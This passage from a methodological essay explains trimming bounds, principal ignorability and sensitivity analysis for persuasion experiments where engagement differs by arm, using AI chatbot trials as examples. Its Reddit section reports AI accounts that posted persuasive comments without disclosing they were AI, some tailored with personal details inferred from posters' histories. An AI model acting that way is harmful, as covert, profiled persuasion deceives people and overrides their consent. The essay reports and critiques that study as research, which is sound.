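For a normal outcome with standard deviation σ, dropping a share t from one tail moves the average by

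σ × φ(z) / (1 − t),

where z is the cut-off in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve there. In this case, that is 20 × 0.28 / 0.8 = 7 points.

Simply comparing finishers gives the AI a 4-point advantage. The bounds show that, for people who would finish either chat, the AI could be anywhere from 3 points less persuasive than a volunteer to 11 points more. Lee proves that narrowing this range with the same data requires further assumptions. If more people had finished with a volunteer, the researchers would assume monotonicity in the other direction and trim the volunteers' arm instead.

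Sampling error widens the range. With 1,000 people in each arm, each bound has a standard error of about 1.3 points, partly because the researchers have to estimate the share to trim. A 95 per cent interval around the bounds runs from about −5.6 to 13.6 points. A much larger experiment would narrow this interval towards the bounds themselves, −3 to 11, but no further.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the researchers find the lower bound by dropping people who said yes and the upper bound by dropping people who said no. Suppose 450 of the 750 finishers in the AI arm sign a petition (60 per cent), compared with 330 of the 600 in the volunteer arm (55 per cent). Dropping 150 signers from the AI arm leaves 300 signers out of 600, or 50 per cent. Dropping 150 non-signers instead leaves 450 out of 600, or 75 per cent. The effect is therefore between −5 and +20 percentage points.

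### What makes the bounds narrow

The share to trim depends on the ratio of the two engagement rates, not on how many people fail to engage. In the table, the difference between finishers is still 4 points and the standard deviation is still 20.

| Engagement in the two arms | Share trimmed | Bounds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 97% and 95% | 2% | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| 63% and 60% | 5% | 1.9 to 6.1 |
| 75% and 60% | 20% | −3 to 11 |
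| 1.25% and 1% | 20% | −3 to 11 |
| 60% and 30% | 50% | −12 to 20 |

Trimming therefore works well when a few more people leave one arm of an experiment than the other before the final survey, as in the contest between AI and expert debaters. It is much less useful when twice as many people read one message as the other.

Lee's results for Job Corps show that the bounds can be narrow even when most outcomes don't exist. Ninety weeks after assignment, about 54 per cent of people had no wage, but the programme had hardly changed the employment rate. The bounds on its wage effect were 4.2 and 4.3 per cent. Lee also tried an older method, which assumes nothing about who is employed and fills in missing wages with the highest or lowest plausible values. Four years after assignment, that method's bounds ran from a 75 per cent fall to an 80 per cent rise, while the bounds from trimming ran from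 a 3.7 per cent fall to an 11.2 per cent rise.

An assumption about how supportive the extra people are can narrow the range. If the campaign is confident that, after talking with the AI, they support the candidate at least as much as the always-engaged group does, then the always-engaged group's average in that arm is at most 58, and the effect is between −3 and 4 points. If the extra people are less supportive, perhaps because they care less about politics, the effect is between 4 and 11 points. The campaign can't tell from the experiment which assumption is right.

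The campaign can often do better if it also surveys the people who left. Suppose the effect of assignment, comparing everyone in the two arms, is 3 points. If neither chat affects people who don't finish it, then

3 = 0.6 × (effect on the always-engaged group) + 0.15 × (effect on the extra people).

For the extra people, the effect is the difference between hearing the AI's arguments and hearing no argument. If the campaign believes this effect is between 0 and 10 points, the AI's advantage over volunteers for the always-engaged group must be between 2.5 and 5 points. This range is much narrower than −3 to 11, but it requires the exclusion restriction as well as monotonicity. The exclusion restriction is doubtful here because people who leave halfway have already heard half the case.

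Comparing more than two messages at once makes the always-engaged group smaller. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) extends trimming to treatments with many versions or levels, and defines the group as people whose outcomes would be observed under every one of them. In a trial of ten chatbots, that means people who would engage with all ten. Researchers could compare the chatbots in pairs instead, but each comparison would then describe a different group.

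### When a chatbot attracts some people and repels others

Monotonicity is easiest to defend when one arm is less trouble than the other. If two groups get the same chatbot but one waits longer for replies, probably few people would finish only the slow version. Monotonicity is harder to defend when the arms appeal to different people. Some people distrust AI and would talk only to a volunteer, while others find a machine less awkward. A personalised message may please some readers and unsettle others. If one arm gets a political chat and the other a chat about recycling, supporters may stay only for the political chat and opponents only for the recycling one.

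When this happens, trimming can give a precise answer that is wrong. In the earlier example where 60 per cent of people finished each chat, the two groups of finishers differed by 5 points although the chatbot had no effect. Because the engagement rates are equal, the procedure trims nobody, and both bounds are 5 points.

Small violations of monotonicity can make the bounds miss the true effect. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) constructs a case in which monotonicity is roughly true and the treatment has no effect on the always-engaged group, but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. The paper proposes a weaker, probabilistic version of monotonicity that gives more robust bounds.

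A researcher who doubts monotonicity can calculate how the bounds change as the share of people who would finish only the volunteer's chat increases. If there are any such people, the always-engaged group is smaller than 60 per cent, and the researcher has to trim both arms. The table shows how the bounds change for the campaign's experiment, with a standard deviation of 20 in both arms.

| Would finish only the volunteer's chat | Would finish either chat | Trimmed from the AI's arm | Trimmed from the volunteers' arm | Bounds, in points |
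|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 0% | −3 to 11 |
| 2% | 58% | 23% | 3% | −5 to 13 |
| 5% | 55% | 27% | 8% | −8 to 16 |
| 10% | 50% | 33% | 17% | −13 to 21 |
| 25% | 35% | 53% | 42% | −26 to 34 |

The last row is the worst case. Only 25 per cent of the AI's arm failed to finish, so at most 25 per cent of people would finish only the volunteer's chat, and at least 60 − 25 = 35 per cent would finish either chat. This reasoning, which Lee credits to Zhang and Rubin, does not require monotonicity, but the resulting range of −26 to 34 points is too wide to be of much use.

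Without monotonicity or a similar assumption, trimming also works only if the two arms' engagement rates add up to more than 100 per cent. Otherwise, the two arms could engage entirely different people, and the always-engaged group could be empty. If 10 per cent of people reply to one chatbot and 12 per cent to another, the data can't rule out that nobody would reply to both. Most campaigns that text the public have reply rates far too low to meet this condition, so without such an assumption they can learn nothing about the always-engaged group from trimming.

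### Trimming within groups

Characteristics measured before assignment can narrow the bounds. The researcher splits the sample into groups of similar people, trims within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the always-engaged people. The next section covers a different method, which weights individuals by their predicted chance of engaging.

The range shrinks because people within a group have similar outcomes, so it matters less which of them the researcher drops. Semenova (2020) shows in *Generalized Lee Bounds* that if the unpredictable part of the outcome varies equally for everyone, the width of the range is proportional to that part's standard deviation. If the earlier characteristics predicted the outcome perfectly, the two bounds would be equal.

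Persuasion experiments are well placed to benefit from this because researchers can ask for people's opinions beforehand. If the panel's previous answers predicted 81 per cent of the variation in their later ones, as in the Los Angeles canvassing experiment, the part of their support that those answers didn't predict would have a standard deviation of 8.7 points rather than 20. The bounds would then be about 1 and 7 points, assuming the adjusted difference between finishers were still 4 points and the share to trim were the same at every level of prior support. If the share varies with prior support, the range is usually even narrower.

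Dividing people into groups can also help when assignment increases some people's engagement and decreases others'. Semenova replaces monotonicity with a conditional version, which allows the direction to differ between groups but requires it to be the same for everyone within a group.

Suppose half of the campaign's panel is under 50. Among them, 90 per cent finish the AI's chat and 50 per cent finish the volunteer's. Among older people, 60 per cent finish the AI's and 70 per cent finish the volunteer's. The overall rates are again 75 and 60 per cent. In both arms, average support for the candidate is 67 among younger finishers and 45 among older finishers. The average is about 58 for all the AI's finishers and about 54 for all the volunteer's, only because a larger share of the AI's finishers are young.

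Ignoring age, the bounds would be roughly −3 to 11, as before. To account for age, the researcher trims each age group separately. If support within each group has a standard deviation of 17, dropping 44 per cent of the AI's younger finishers gives a range of about −12 to 12 for younger people. Dropping 14 per cent of the volunteers' older finishers gives −4.5 to 4.5 for older people. The weighted average of the two ranges is −8 to 8, which is slightly wider than the range that ignores age but is centred on zero rather than in the AI's favour.

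Semenova finds that monotonicity fails for Job Corps, the programme for which Lee developed the method. Allowing the direction of the programme's effect on employment to vary gives a wage effect of 4.0 to 4.6 per cent at week 90, so Lee's conclusion hardly changes.

*Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2023) applies the same idea to an experiment that closely resembles a chatbot trial. Santoro and Broockman invited 986 people to video chat with a supporter of another political party about their perfect day. They told a randomly chosen group, but not the rest, about their partner's politics. Of those told, 45.2 per cent completed the conversation and the survey after it, compared with 39.5 per cent of the others. Among people who completed both, those who had been told felt warmer towards the other party's voters.

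The higher completion rate suggests that some people found the idea of meeting an opponent intriguing. But people who strongly dislike the other party might well have left on hearing who their partner was, and Samii and colleagues' test suggests that monotonicity fails. The two completion rates add up to less than 100 per cent, so the worst-case method would give no answer. Samii and colleagues instead used a machine-learning method to predict who would complete the study under each condition from age, gender, race, education, party and previous warmth. Their bounds on the effect for people who would complete it either way were 0.272 and 0.355 on a rescaled measure of warmth, both significantly above zero.

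That range is very narrow for an experiment in which more than half of the participants had no outcome. It depends on the assumption that the measured characteristics determine whether each person would become more or less likely to take part after learning about their partner. If two people of the same age, party and previous warmth would react in opposite ways, the bounds could be wrong. Measuring more characteristics makes the assumption more believable, but Semenova points out that once a researcher has used all the measured characteristics, the remaining assumption can't be tested. For otherwise typical participants, the range excluded zero only among those under 30.

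Researchers should therefore report both the basic and the narrower bounds, so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from the data on earlier characteristics. The election-rumour study in a later section is an example of using trimming bounds for an AI chatbot.

### Deltas and deleted posts on Reddit

Researchers ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They could observe persuasion only if the poster recorded it. To do so, a poster replies to the successful comment with a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains why their view changed. Other readers can award deltas too, but *Winning Arguments* (2016), a study of the forum's discussions, counts only those from the original poster.

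Researchers at the University of Zurich describe the experiment in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts without disclosing that an AI had written the comments. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also got the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's Reddit history. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used a model they had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts for each post, picked one through a knockout tournament judged by a language model, and usually posted it about 15 minutes later.

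Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the team apologised and decided not to publish the results after the forum's members objected to being included in an experiment without being asked.

The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. For the remaining posts, the table gives the share of comments that earned a delta. The last column shows what that share would be if none of the deleted posts had a delta and the same proportion of posts was deleted in each condition.

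| Condition | Earned a delta, remaining posts | 95 per cent interval | Earned a delta, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 8.1% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 7.6% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 4.1% |
| Human comments, not randomised | 2.7% | 2–3% | – |

If a post stayed up and the comment earned no delta, the researchers correctly counted the outcome as zero rather than missing, because the poster recorded no change of view. This applies whether she rejected the argument or never read it. The result is therefore the effect of assignment on recorded changes of view. It can differ from the effect on opinions, because some posters change their minds without awarding a delta and others may award one out of politeness.

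Most comments on the forum get no response from the poster. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) examines nearly 3.7 million comments on the forum's social and political posts. Posters gave deltas to 38,165 of them and answered another 504,550 without giving one. Deltas went to 1.0 per cent of all comments but 7.0 per cent of those with a response, so an analyst who kept only those would report a rate seven times as high. If posters are more inclined to answer personalised comments than generic ones, that analyst would also be comparing different kinds of posters. The Zurich team avoided this problem by counting comments with no response as zeros.

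The analysis contains no outcome for deleted posts, not even a zero. These posts were deleted after the AI commented, so the comment could have affected the deletion. A poster might delete her post because she lost the argument, or because the stranger who replied seemed to know too much about her.

The reported intervals imply that about 160 posts remained in each condition. If the researchers assigned similar numbers of posts to each, the deletion rates were also similar, and there would be little to trim under monotonicity. Without monotonicity, the bounds give no information. Only 45 per cent of posts remained in each condition, and because the two rates add up to less than 100 per cent, it is possible that no post would have remained under both.

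Even so, selective deletion probably doesn't explain the gap between the personalised and community-aligned comments. On the deleted posts, the community-aligned comments would have needed to earn deltas about 7 percentage points more often than the personalised ones to cancel the 9-point gap on the remaining posts. Posters might also have deleted their posts for reasons other than the AI comment. The evidence that personalising the comments helped is much weaker, since the personalised and generic conditions differ by only 1.2 points and their intervals overlap almost completely.

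The comparison with human commenters, which produced the figure of three to six times the human rate, is weaker, and bounds can't fix it. Trimming relies on random assignment to make the two arms alike before anyone engages, and nobody assigned posts to human commenters. The AI commented once on each post, usually within minutes, and skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, while people commented whenever and wherever they liked. The researchers found that the AI's advantage remained after they controlled for how quickly each comment appeared, and all three AI rates stay above 2.7 per cent even if every deleted post counts as a failure. But the people whose posts the AI answered may have been easier to persuade than those whose posts drew most of the human comments. A fair test would have randomly assigned some of the eligible posts to a human writer with the same deadline,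 and recorded each delta as it arrived so that later deletions couldn't erase it.

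## Using earlier characteristics to predict who would engage

Trimming bounds allow for the possibility that the extra people in one arm are its most supportive members or its least supportive. Researchers who surveyed everyone before the trial can see what sort of people abandon a political chat and give similar people less weight in the other arm. This produces a single estimate instead of a range, but it requires a strong assumption about the people who leave.

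### What the assumption says

*Principal ignorability* is the assumption that, among people with the same measured earlier characteristics, engagement type is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose many opponents of a candidate gave the same answers in an earlier survey. Some would finish a chat whether it was about the candidate or recycling, and others would finish it only if it was about recycling. Under principal ignorability, both groups would support the candidate equally, on average, after the recycling chat.

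Booil Jo and Elizabeth Stuart used this idea in 2009 for trials in which only the treatment group can take part. Peng Ding and Jiannan Lu extended it to the other engagement types in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*. In *Principal Score Methods* (2016), Feller, Mealli and Miratrix consider the method useful but call versions of the assumption "quite strong in practice".

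The assumption would certainly hold if the earlier characteristics predicted engagement perfectly, as *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) points out. Everyone with the same characteristics would then be the same engagement type. Real predictions are far from perfect, so the assumption is still needed for the differences in engagement type that they miss.

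### Weighting the placebo arm

The method is simplest when persuasion can only lower engagement, so that anyone who finishes the persuasive chat would also have finished the placebo. The people who finish the persuasive chat are then exactly the always-engaged group. Those who finish the placebo also include people who would have left the persuasive chat. To correct for them, the researcher gives each placebo finisher the weight

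predicted engagement rate under persuasion / predicted engagement rate under placebo,

using the rates for people with the same earlier characteristics.

In this example, the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and each arm contains 1,000 people.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| People in each arm | 500 | 500 |
| Finish the persuasive chat | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
| Finish the placebo chat | 350 (70%) | 400 (80%) |
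| Average support for the candidate | 40 | 60 |
| Weight for each placebo finisher | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |

The average among finishers in the persuasive arm is (200 × 40 + 400 × 60) / 600 = 53.3. In the placebo arm it is (350 × 40 + 400 × 60) / 750 = 50.7, so comparing finishers without weighting gives a false effect of +2.7 points. After weighting, the 350 opponents in the placebo arm count as 200, so the placebo average becomes 53.3 and the estimated effect is zero. Weighting reduces precision only slightly here, since the 750 weighted finishers are about as informative as 700 unweighted ones.

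Now suppose that opponents who would stay for the persuasive chat average 45 rather than 40. Opponents who finish the placebo still average 40, so those who would have left the persuasive chat must average 33.3. The average among persuasive finishers rises to 55, while the weighted placebo average remains 53.3, leaving a false effect of about +1.7 points. Weighting removes the bias from having fewer opponents in one arm, but it can't correct for which opponents stayed.

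Researchers can check the weights before looking at any outcomes. Opponents make up 47 per cent of placebo finishers before weighting and 33 per cent afterwards, which matches the persuasive arm. Ding and Lu recommend checking other characteristics in the same way and improving the prediction model if they don't match. Doing this before seeing the outcomes prevents researchers from choosing the model that gives the result they want. But balance checks cover only measured characteristics, so the weights would pass this one in both versions of the example.

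If the control arm gets no message, the researcher weights everyone in it by their predicted chance of reading the message. This version needs a stronger form of the assumption, that would-be readers and non-readers with the same characteristics are equally supportive. But it doesn't need the exclusion restriction, and Ding and Lu show that researchers can test the two assumptions together. Suppose support averages 52 among non-readers in the persuasive arm and 54 in the control arm, weighted to resemble them. Either sending the message lowered non-readers' support by 2 points, or non-readers were already less supportive than their earlier answers suggested. Researchers can't tell which from this test, but a gap larger than sampling error would show that at least one assumption is wrong.

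The same approach can help explain why a chatbot persuades some people more than others. If it persuades younger voters more than older ones, younger voters may be more likely to engage, or the chatbot may have a larger effect on the younger voters who do engage. *Estimation of heterogeneous principal effects under principal ignorability* (2026) develops a way to separate these explanations.

### Which characteristics to use

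Researchers should use characteristics that predict both engagement and the outcome. Prior attitude toward the candidate is usually the most useful. Interest in politics and past use of chatbots are also useful, because they affect who will stay in a political conversation with an AI. Age and education alone are unlikely to be enough.

Every predictor must be measured before assignment, as *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* advises for models that predict whether patients will follow their treatment. This rules out the number of turns, the sentiment of a person's replies and anything else from the transcript after the two conversations diverge, because the assigned AI helped produce them. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms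 the conversation and the troll makes it worse, so the same assignment produces two very different transcripts.

Using the transcript would also match the wrong people. If a persuasive chatbot softens the tone of some hostile opponents, an analyst who matches on tone would compare them with people in the placebo arm who were mild from the start. The two groups' opinions could then look similar even if the chatbot had changed some minds. Analysts can safely use replies to a fixed opening that is identical in both arms.

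Even good measures of a person may not predict engagement on a particular day. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) describes an experiment with 759 business students, each assigned to talk with an AI tool before two of ten class discussions. Among the 504 students whose sessions the researchers observed, at least 92 per cent of those assigned to each session started a conversation, but the share who talked for at least ten minutes ranged from 38 to 67 per cent across sessions. Because the researchers assigned students to sessions at random, such a wide range is probably due more to the material or the time of term than to differences between students.

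### Protection against a wrong model

The weights can be wrong if the model that predicts engagement is wrong. A doubly robust estimate adds a model that predicts outcomes, and is right in large samples if either model is right. In the first example, the analyst predicts how people who finished the persuasive chat would have answered after the placebo, averages these predictions, and adds the weighted average prediction error among placebo finishers. If the outcome model correctly predicts 40 for opponents and 60 for supporters, the predictions average 53.3 and the errors average zero, whatever the weights. If the model predicts 50.7 for everyone but the weights are right, the errors average 2.7 and the total is again 53.3. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2020), in *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability*, derive triply robust estimates, which also model assignment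 and need two of the three models to be right. In a randomised trial the researcher knows the assignment probabilities, so only one of the other two models has to be right. These estimates don't solve the problem of an important characteristic missing from the data, because principal ignorability then fails.

### Varying the assumption

Since the data can't confirm principal ignorability, researchers should show how the answer changes as it becomes less true. Ding and Lu do this with a sensitivity parameter, a number that the analyst sets rather than estimates. For the placebo arm in the example, it is

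ε = average outcome of people who would finish only the placebo / average outcome of the always-engaged group,

comparing people with the same earlier characteristics. Principal ignorability means that ε = 1. If placebo finishers with those characteristics average m, and a share s of them are always-engaged, the always-engaged average is

m / [s + (1 − s) × ε].

The table applies this to the second version of the example, where people who finish the persuasive chat average 55. Only opponents are affected, because supporters finish both chats at the same rate. The averages in the table are for opponents after the placebo chat.

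| ε | Opponents who would stay for the persuasive chat | Opponents who would leave it | Estimated effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 43.8 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.74 | 45 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 29.0 | −1.1 |

The estimated effect disappears when ε falls to 0.74, meaning that opponents who would leave are about a quarter less supportive than those who would stay. The researcher would report this threshold with the estimate of 1.7 points so that readers can judge whether such a gap is likely. In a real trial, because of sampling error, the evidence for an effect could disappear before ε fell that far.

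A ratio is a poor way to compare opinions because it depends on where the scale starts. Relabelling the 0–100 scale as −50 to 50 would change ε from 0.74 to 3.3 without changing anyone's opinion. *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation* (Nguyen, Stuart and colleagues, 2023) offers several alternatives for trials in which only one arm can engage, including a difference measured in standard deviations. If opponents' support has a standard deviation of 20 points, the 11.7-point gap that removes the effect is about 0.6 standard deviations.

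*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) connects the weighted estimate to trimming bounds with one parameter, Λ. In the example, Λ limits how much knowing a placebo finisher's final opinion could change the odds that she is always-engaged. When Λ is 2, those odds can be anywhere from half to twice what her earlier characteristics predict. Principal ignorability holds when Λ is 1, and the range of possible effects approaches the trimming bounds as Λ grows. If opponents' support is normally distributed, the effect is between 0.8 and 2.6 points when Λ is 1.5. The range first includes zero when Λ is about 2.15. With no limit on Λ, it runs from −2.9 to 6.2.

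Park and colleagues applied their method to a 2008 lottery in Oregon that let low-income adults apply for public health insurance. They estimated how winning affected the mental health of people who would enrol only if they won. Under principal ignorability, the estimate was 0.29 points on a mental-health scale, with a standard error of 0.32, so it was indistinguishable from zero. Even ignoring sampling error, the range of possible estimates included zero once Λ reached 1.05. At Λ = 1.5, the range ran from −2.4 to 3.1, and a larger sample would not have narrowed it.

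This fragility arises partly because only about 27 per cent of the lottery losers without insurance would have enrolled if they had won. The researchers therefore had to infer the average for a small part of the group without knowing who belonged to it. The problem would be much worse in a trial that texts voters and sends the control group nothing, if only one voter in a hundred replies.

To decide how far the parameter should go, Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, suggest comparing the unmeasured trait needed to explain away a result with traits the researchers measured. Their "principal E-value" is the strength that such a trait would need if it were equally strongly related to engagement type and to the outcome. It is about 2 for the opponents in the example, so the trait might be twice as common among those who stay as among those who leave, and double a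 person's average support. A trait more weakly related to engagement type would need a stronger link to the outcome, and vice versa.

This check gave very different results on two datasets. In a European study of damp housing and depression, an unmeasured trait as strong as smoking, employment or any of the other measured traits would not have explained away the result. In the Job Corps data, a trait as strong as age or education would have been enough to explain away the results for both men and women. For AI persuasion, interest in politics would be a useful benchmark. If an unmeasured trait no stronger than that could remove the effect, the estimate deserves little confidence.

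### Buyer types in online advertising

All the calculations above assume that persuasion never makes anyone engage who otherwise wouldn't. If some people would finish a political chat but not one about recycling, the researcher has to weight both arms and assume how closely the decisions to finish each chat are related. Among the supporters in the example, 80 per cent finish each chat. The share who would finish whichever chat they were given is 80 per cent if nobody would finish only the political one, but 64 per cent if the two decisions are independent.

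In *Pseudo-strata learning via maximizing misclassification reward*, Luo, Wu and Geng (2025) analysed 20,000 records from the advertising company Criteo. They divided users into always buyers, never buyers, persuadable buyers and discouraged buyers, according to whether they would buy under each of two conditions. With the same data, the estimated share of always buyers rose from 5 per cent to over 60 per cent as the assumed relationship between the two decisions went from independence to strong dependence.

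Luo and colleagues assume that some characteristics affect revenue separately from the others, rather than assuming principal ignorability, and use revenue to help predict each user's type. They call the predicted types "pseudo-strata" and choose them to maximise expected revenue, so a mistake matters more if it leads to a costly decision about whom to show an advertisement. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true types, the method classified only about 40 per cent of people correctly. This is a good reason to weight people by their chance of being each type rather than treat their predicted types as certain. Feller and colleagues also find that weighting is generally better than dividing people into subgroups by predicted type.

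The application is weak evidence about advertising itself. Nobody randomised the "treatment", which was having fewer than 20 clicks on a product in the past week, and people who click often may want the product more. Every record came from someone who had clicked on an advertisement, so the data don't cover people who clicked on none.

The 2026 papers by Park and colleagues and by Chen, Harhay and Li illustrate their methods with insurance, housing and job training rather than AI systems. An AI trial could use the same methods if it measured the right characteristics beforehand, but predicting who will stay may be harder when a chatbot adapts to each person.

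### One estimate or a wide range

The main argument against relying on principal ignorability is that people leave a persuasive conversation for reasons closely tied to persuasion. Among voters who gave the same earlier answers, those who stay may already have been growing more favorable to the candidate, and the weighted estimate of the chatbot's effect would then include some of that difference. The standard error doesn't account for this bias. Trimming bounds avoid the problem but still require monotonicity or a similar assumption.

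One argument for the assumption is that trimming bounds allow for some very unlikely possibilities. In the example, the ends of the range from −2.9 to 6.2 require every opponent who would leave to be more supportive than every opponent who would stay, or the reverse. People also leave chats because they are bored, interrupted or slow at typing, so the two groups should overlap heavily. A researcher who reports only the bounds may discard useful evidence about who left.

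Better measurement reduces the disagreement. If earlier answers predicted opponents' later support as well as they predicted opinions in the Los Angeles canvassing experiment, the trimming bounds in the example would narrow to between −0.3 and 3.7, and the single estimate would depend less on principal ignorability. It depends on that assumption much more when researchers know only people's age, sex and education, and the bounds are then a better guide to what the trial has found.

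Researchers should report the weighted estimate, the bounds, and the value of the sensitivity parameter at which the conclusion changes. The principal ignorability assumption is most useful when comparing everyone assigned to each arm can't answer the question, for example because both arms get persuasive messages or because people who leave have no outcome to measure.

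## A worked case: an AI chatbot against election rumours in 2024

Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, Linegar and colleagues tested whether AI-written corrections could protect voters from false rumours about election fraud. Almost a third of the people assigned to their chatbot barely used it, and more people gave up on the chat about rumours than on the placebo. The paper reports enough about who engaged to try several methods from earlier sections on the same data.

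### The experiment

The polling company YouGov surveyed 5,432 registered voters from its online panel between 24 October and 4 November. Participants first rated their agreement with false statements about elections, from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). They also rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence that ballots across the country would be counted accurately.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person a format, a topic and a condition. The format was a chatbot for 4,808 people and a pair of articles for the other 624. The topic was rumours about either non-citizens swinging elections in Arizona and Nevada or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. About half the participants got corrections of the rumours on their topic. The rest got a placebo about making a voting plan and laws that bar people with serious criminal convictions from voting.

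OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the articles, using a prompt the team had developed for an earlier experiment, described in *Prebunking Elections Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024). The chatbot drew on the same articles and on facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency. It followed a script, with one AI agent interpreting each message, a second tracking the conversation's place in the script, and a third writing the reply.

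Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims and rated the statements again. The experiment therefore measures how well a correction protects people from a rumour they see a few minutes later. Average belief in the assigned rumours rose by 0.19 points in the placebo group and fell by 0.13 in the correction group. The effect of being assigned to the correction group was −0.320 points, with a standard error of 0.054.

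The researchers surveyed 4,385 of the participants again after the election, when the effect was −0.200 (standard error 0.079). The corrections also reduced belief by about half a point both times in rumours on the topic a person had not been assigned. Confidence in the national count rose by 0.163 points at first. After Donald Trump won, Republicans in both arms became much more confident, and the difference between the arms fell to 0.077, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

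### The engaged-only estimate

The researchers repeated the analysis on people who had engaged, meaning they sent the chatbot at least three messages or spent at least five seconds on each assigned article page. This left 3,782 of the 5,191 people with complete data. The estimated effect on rumour belief grew to −0.463 (standard error 0.064).

Linegar and colleagues attribute the increase to dilution, since the full sample includes people who saw little or none of their assigned material. They keep the full-sample estimate as their main result because it preserves the randomised comparison, and treat the engaged-only estimate as a robustness check. That is the right choice, because the increase could have causes other than dilution. The table shows the share of chatbot users who engaged.

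| | Correction | Placebo | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 66.8% | 71.9% | −5.1 |
| Independents and others | 70.3% | 71.4% | −1.1 |
| Republicans | 64.3% | 70.9% | −6.6 |
| Everyone | 67.0% | 71.4% | −4.4 |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). Republicans' initial belief in the rumours averaged about 7, compared with 2.5 for Democrats, so the corrections may have put off some people who believed the rumours. But the difference among Democrats is nearly as large, which suggests that the chat about rumours was also less inviting for other reasons. Either way, the people who engaged in one arm are not quite comparable to those who engaged in the other.

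### What dilution would predict

If dilution is the whole explanation, dividing the effect of assignment by the share who engaged with a correction gives the effect on engaged people. Among chatbot users, that share was 1,585 of 2,367, or 67.0 per cent, which gives −0.320 / 0.670 = −0.48. Using the share of the whole sample who engaged, 72.9 per cent, gives −0.44, but that share includes people who engaged with the placebo.

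The best denominator is the share of people assigned a correction, in either format, who engaged with it. The paper doesn't report how many article readers passed the five-second test, but nearly all of them must have, because the 3,328 engaged chatbot users and all 624 article readers together make up 72.8 per cent of the sample, almost exactly the share the researchers kept. If every article reader is counted as engaged, 1,887 of the 2,669 people assigned a correction engaged with it, or 70.7 per cent. The estimated effect on those who engaged is −0.45, with a standard error of about 0.08.

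Dividing −0.320 by the difference in engagement between the arms (0.670 − 0.714) would give about +7 points on a 10-point scale. That division is the mistake described earlier for placebo trials.

The correctly rescaled estimate is very close to the engaged-only −0.463, which supports the dilution explanation. The other main results fit it less well.

| Outcome | Effect of assignment | Divided by 0.707 | Engaged-only estimate |
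|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour belief, immediately | −0.320 | −0.45 | −0.463 |
| Rumour belief, after the election | −0.200 | −0.28 | −0.217 |
| Election confidence, immediately | 0.163 | 0.23 | 0.177 |
| Election confidence, after the election | 0.077 | 0.11 | 0.087 |

If dilution were the only difference, every estimate should be about 40 per cent larger among people who engaged. The estimate for immediate rumour belief was 45 per cent larger, but the other three were only 9 to 13 per cent larger. The paper calls the engaged-only estimates uniformly stronger, which is true of these four but not of every estimate by party. For example, the immediate effect on Republicans' election confidence fell from 0.245 to 0.236.

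Sampling error could explain the shortfall. Together, the full-sample and engaged-only estimates imply differences between the arms among the 1,400 or so people who barely engaged of roughly +0.06 for immediate rumour belief (standard error about 0.10) and +0.13 for immediate election confidence (standard error about 0.07). Dilution predicts no difference, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The data are compatible with dilution, but also with a modest effect on people who barely engaged, or with some selection.

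The survey's attention checks do not add support for the dilution explanation. About 37 per cent of participants passed both checks, and the effect on their rumour belief was −0.316, almost the same as for all participants. If inattention had been hiding a much larger effect, it might have appeared in this group. However, people who take surveys carefully may still avoid a chatbot, and with a standard error of 0.083, the effect in this group could be somewhat larger than estimated.

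Dilution also complicates the comparison between formats. In an unweighted analysis, the articles reduced rumour belief by 0.61 points and the chatbot by 0.27. Dividing the chatbot's figure by its 67 per cent engagement rate raises it to 0.40, which narrows the gap by more than a third. The remaining gap of 0.21 points is only a little larger than its standard error of about 0.18. Part of the articles' apparent advantage may be due to their being harder to avoid.

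### People who saw a correction without "engaging"

Rescaling assumes that the corrections had no effect on people who sent fewer than three messages. The script gives reason to doubt this.

The chatbot opened by asking, "Would you like a refresher about claims of election fraud?" It shared the first correction at step 2 and the second at step 3. At step 4, it asked whether the person's view of the claims had changed. The published excerpt omits step 1, but according to the paper, the opening phase could include a brief overview.

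Participants who sent no messages saw at most the opening question. Answering it moved them on to step 1. If that step also needed one answer, a participant's second message triggered the first correction. She could then have read it, been persuaded and left, and the researchers would have counted her as barely engaged. If step 1 needed no answer, one message might have been enough to trigger the correction. The number of messages is only a rough guide to how far a participant got, because the chatbot could repeat a question or ask a follow-up, and participants could skip questions.

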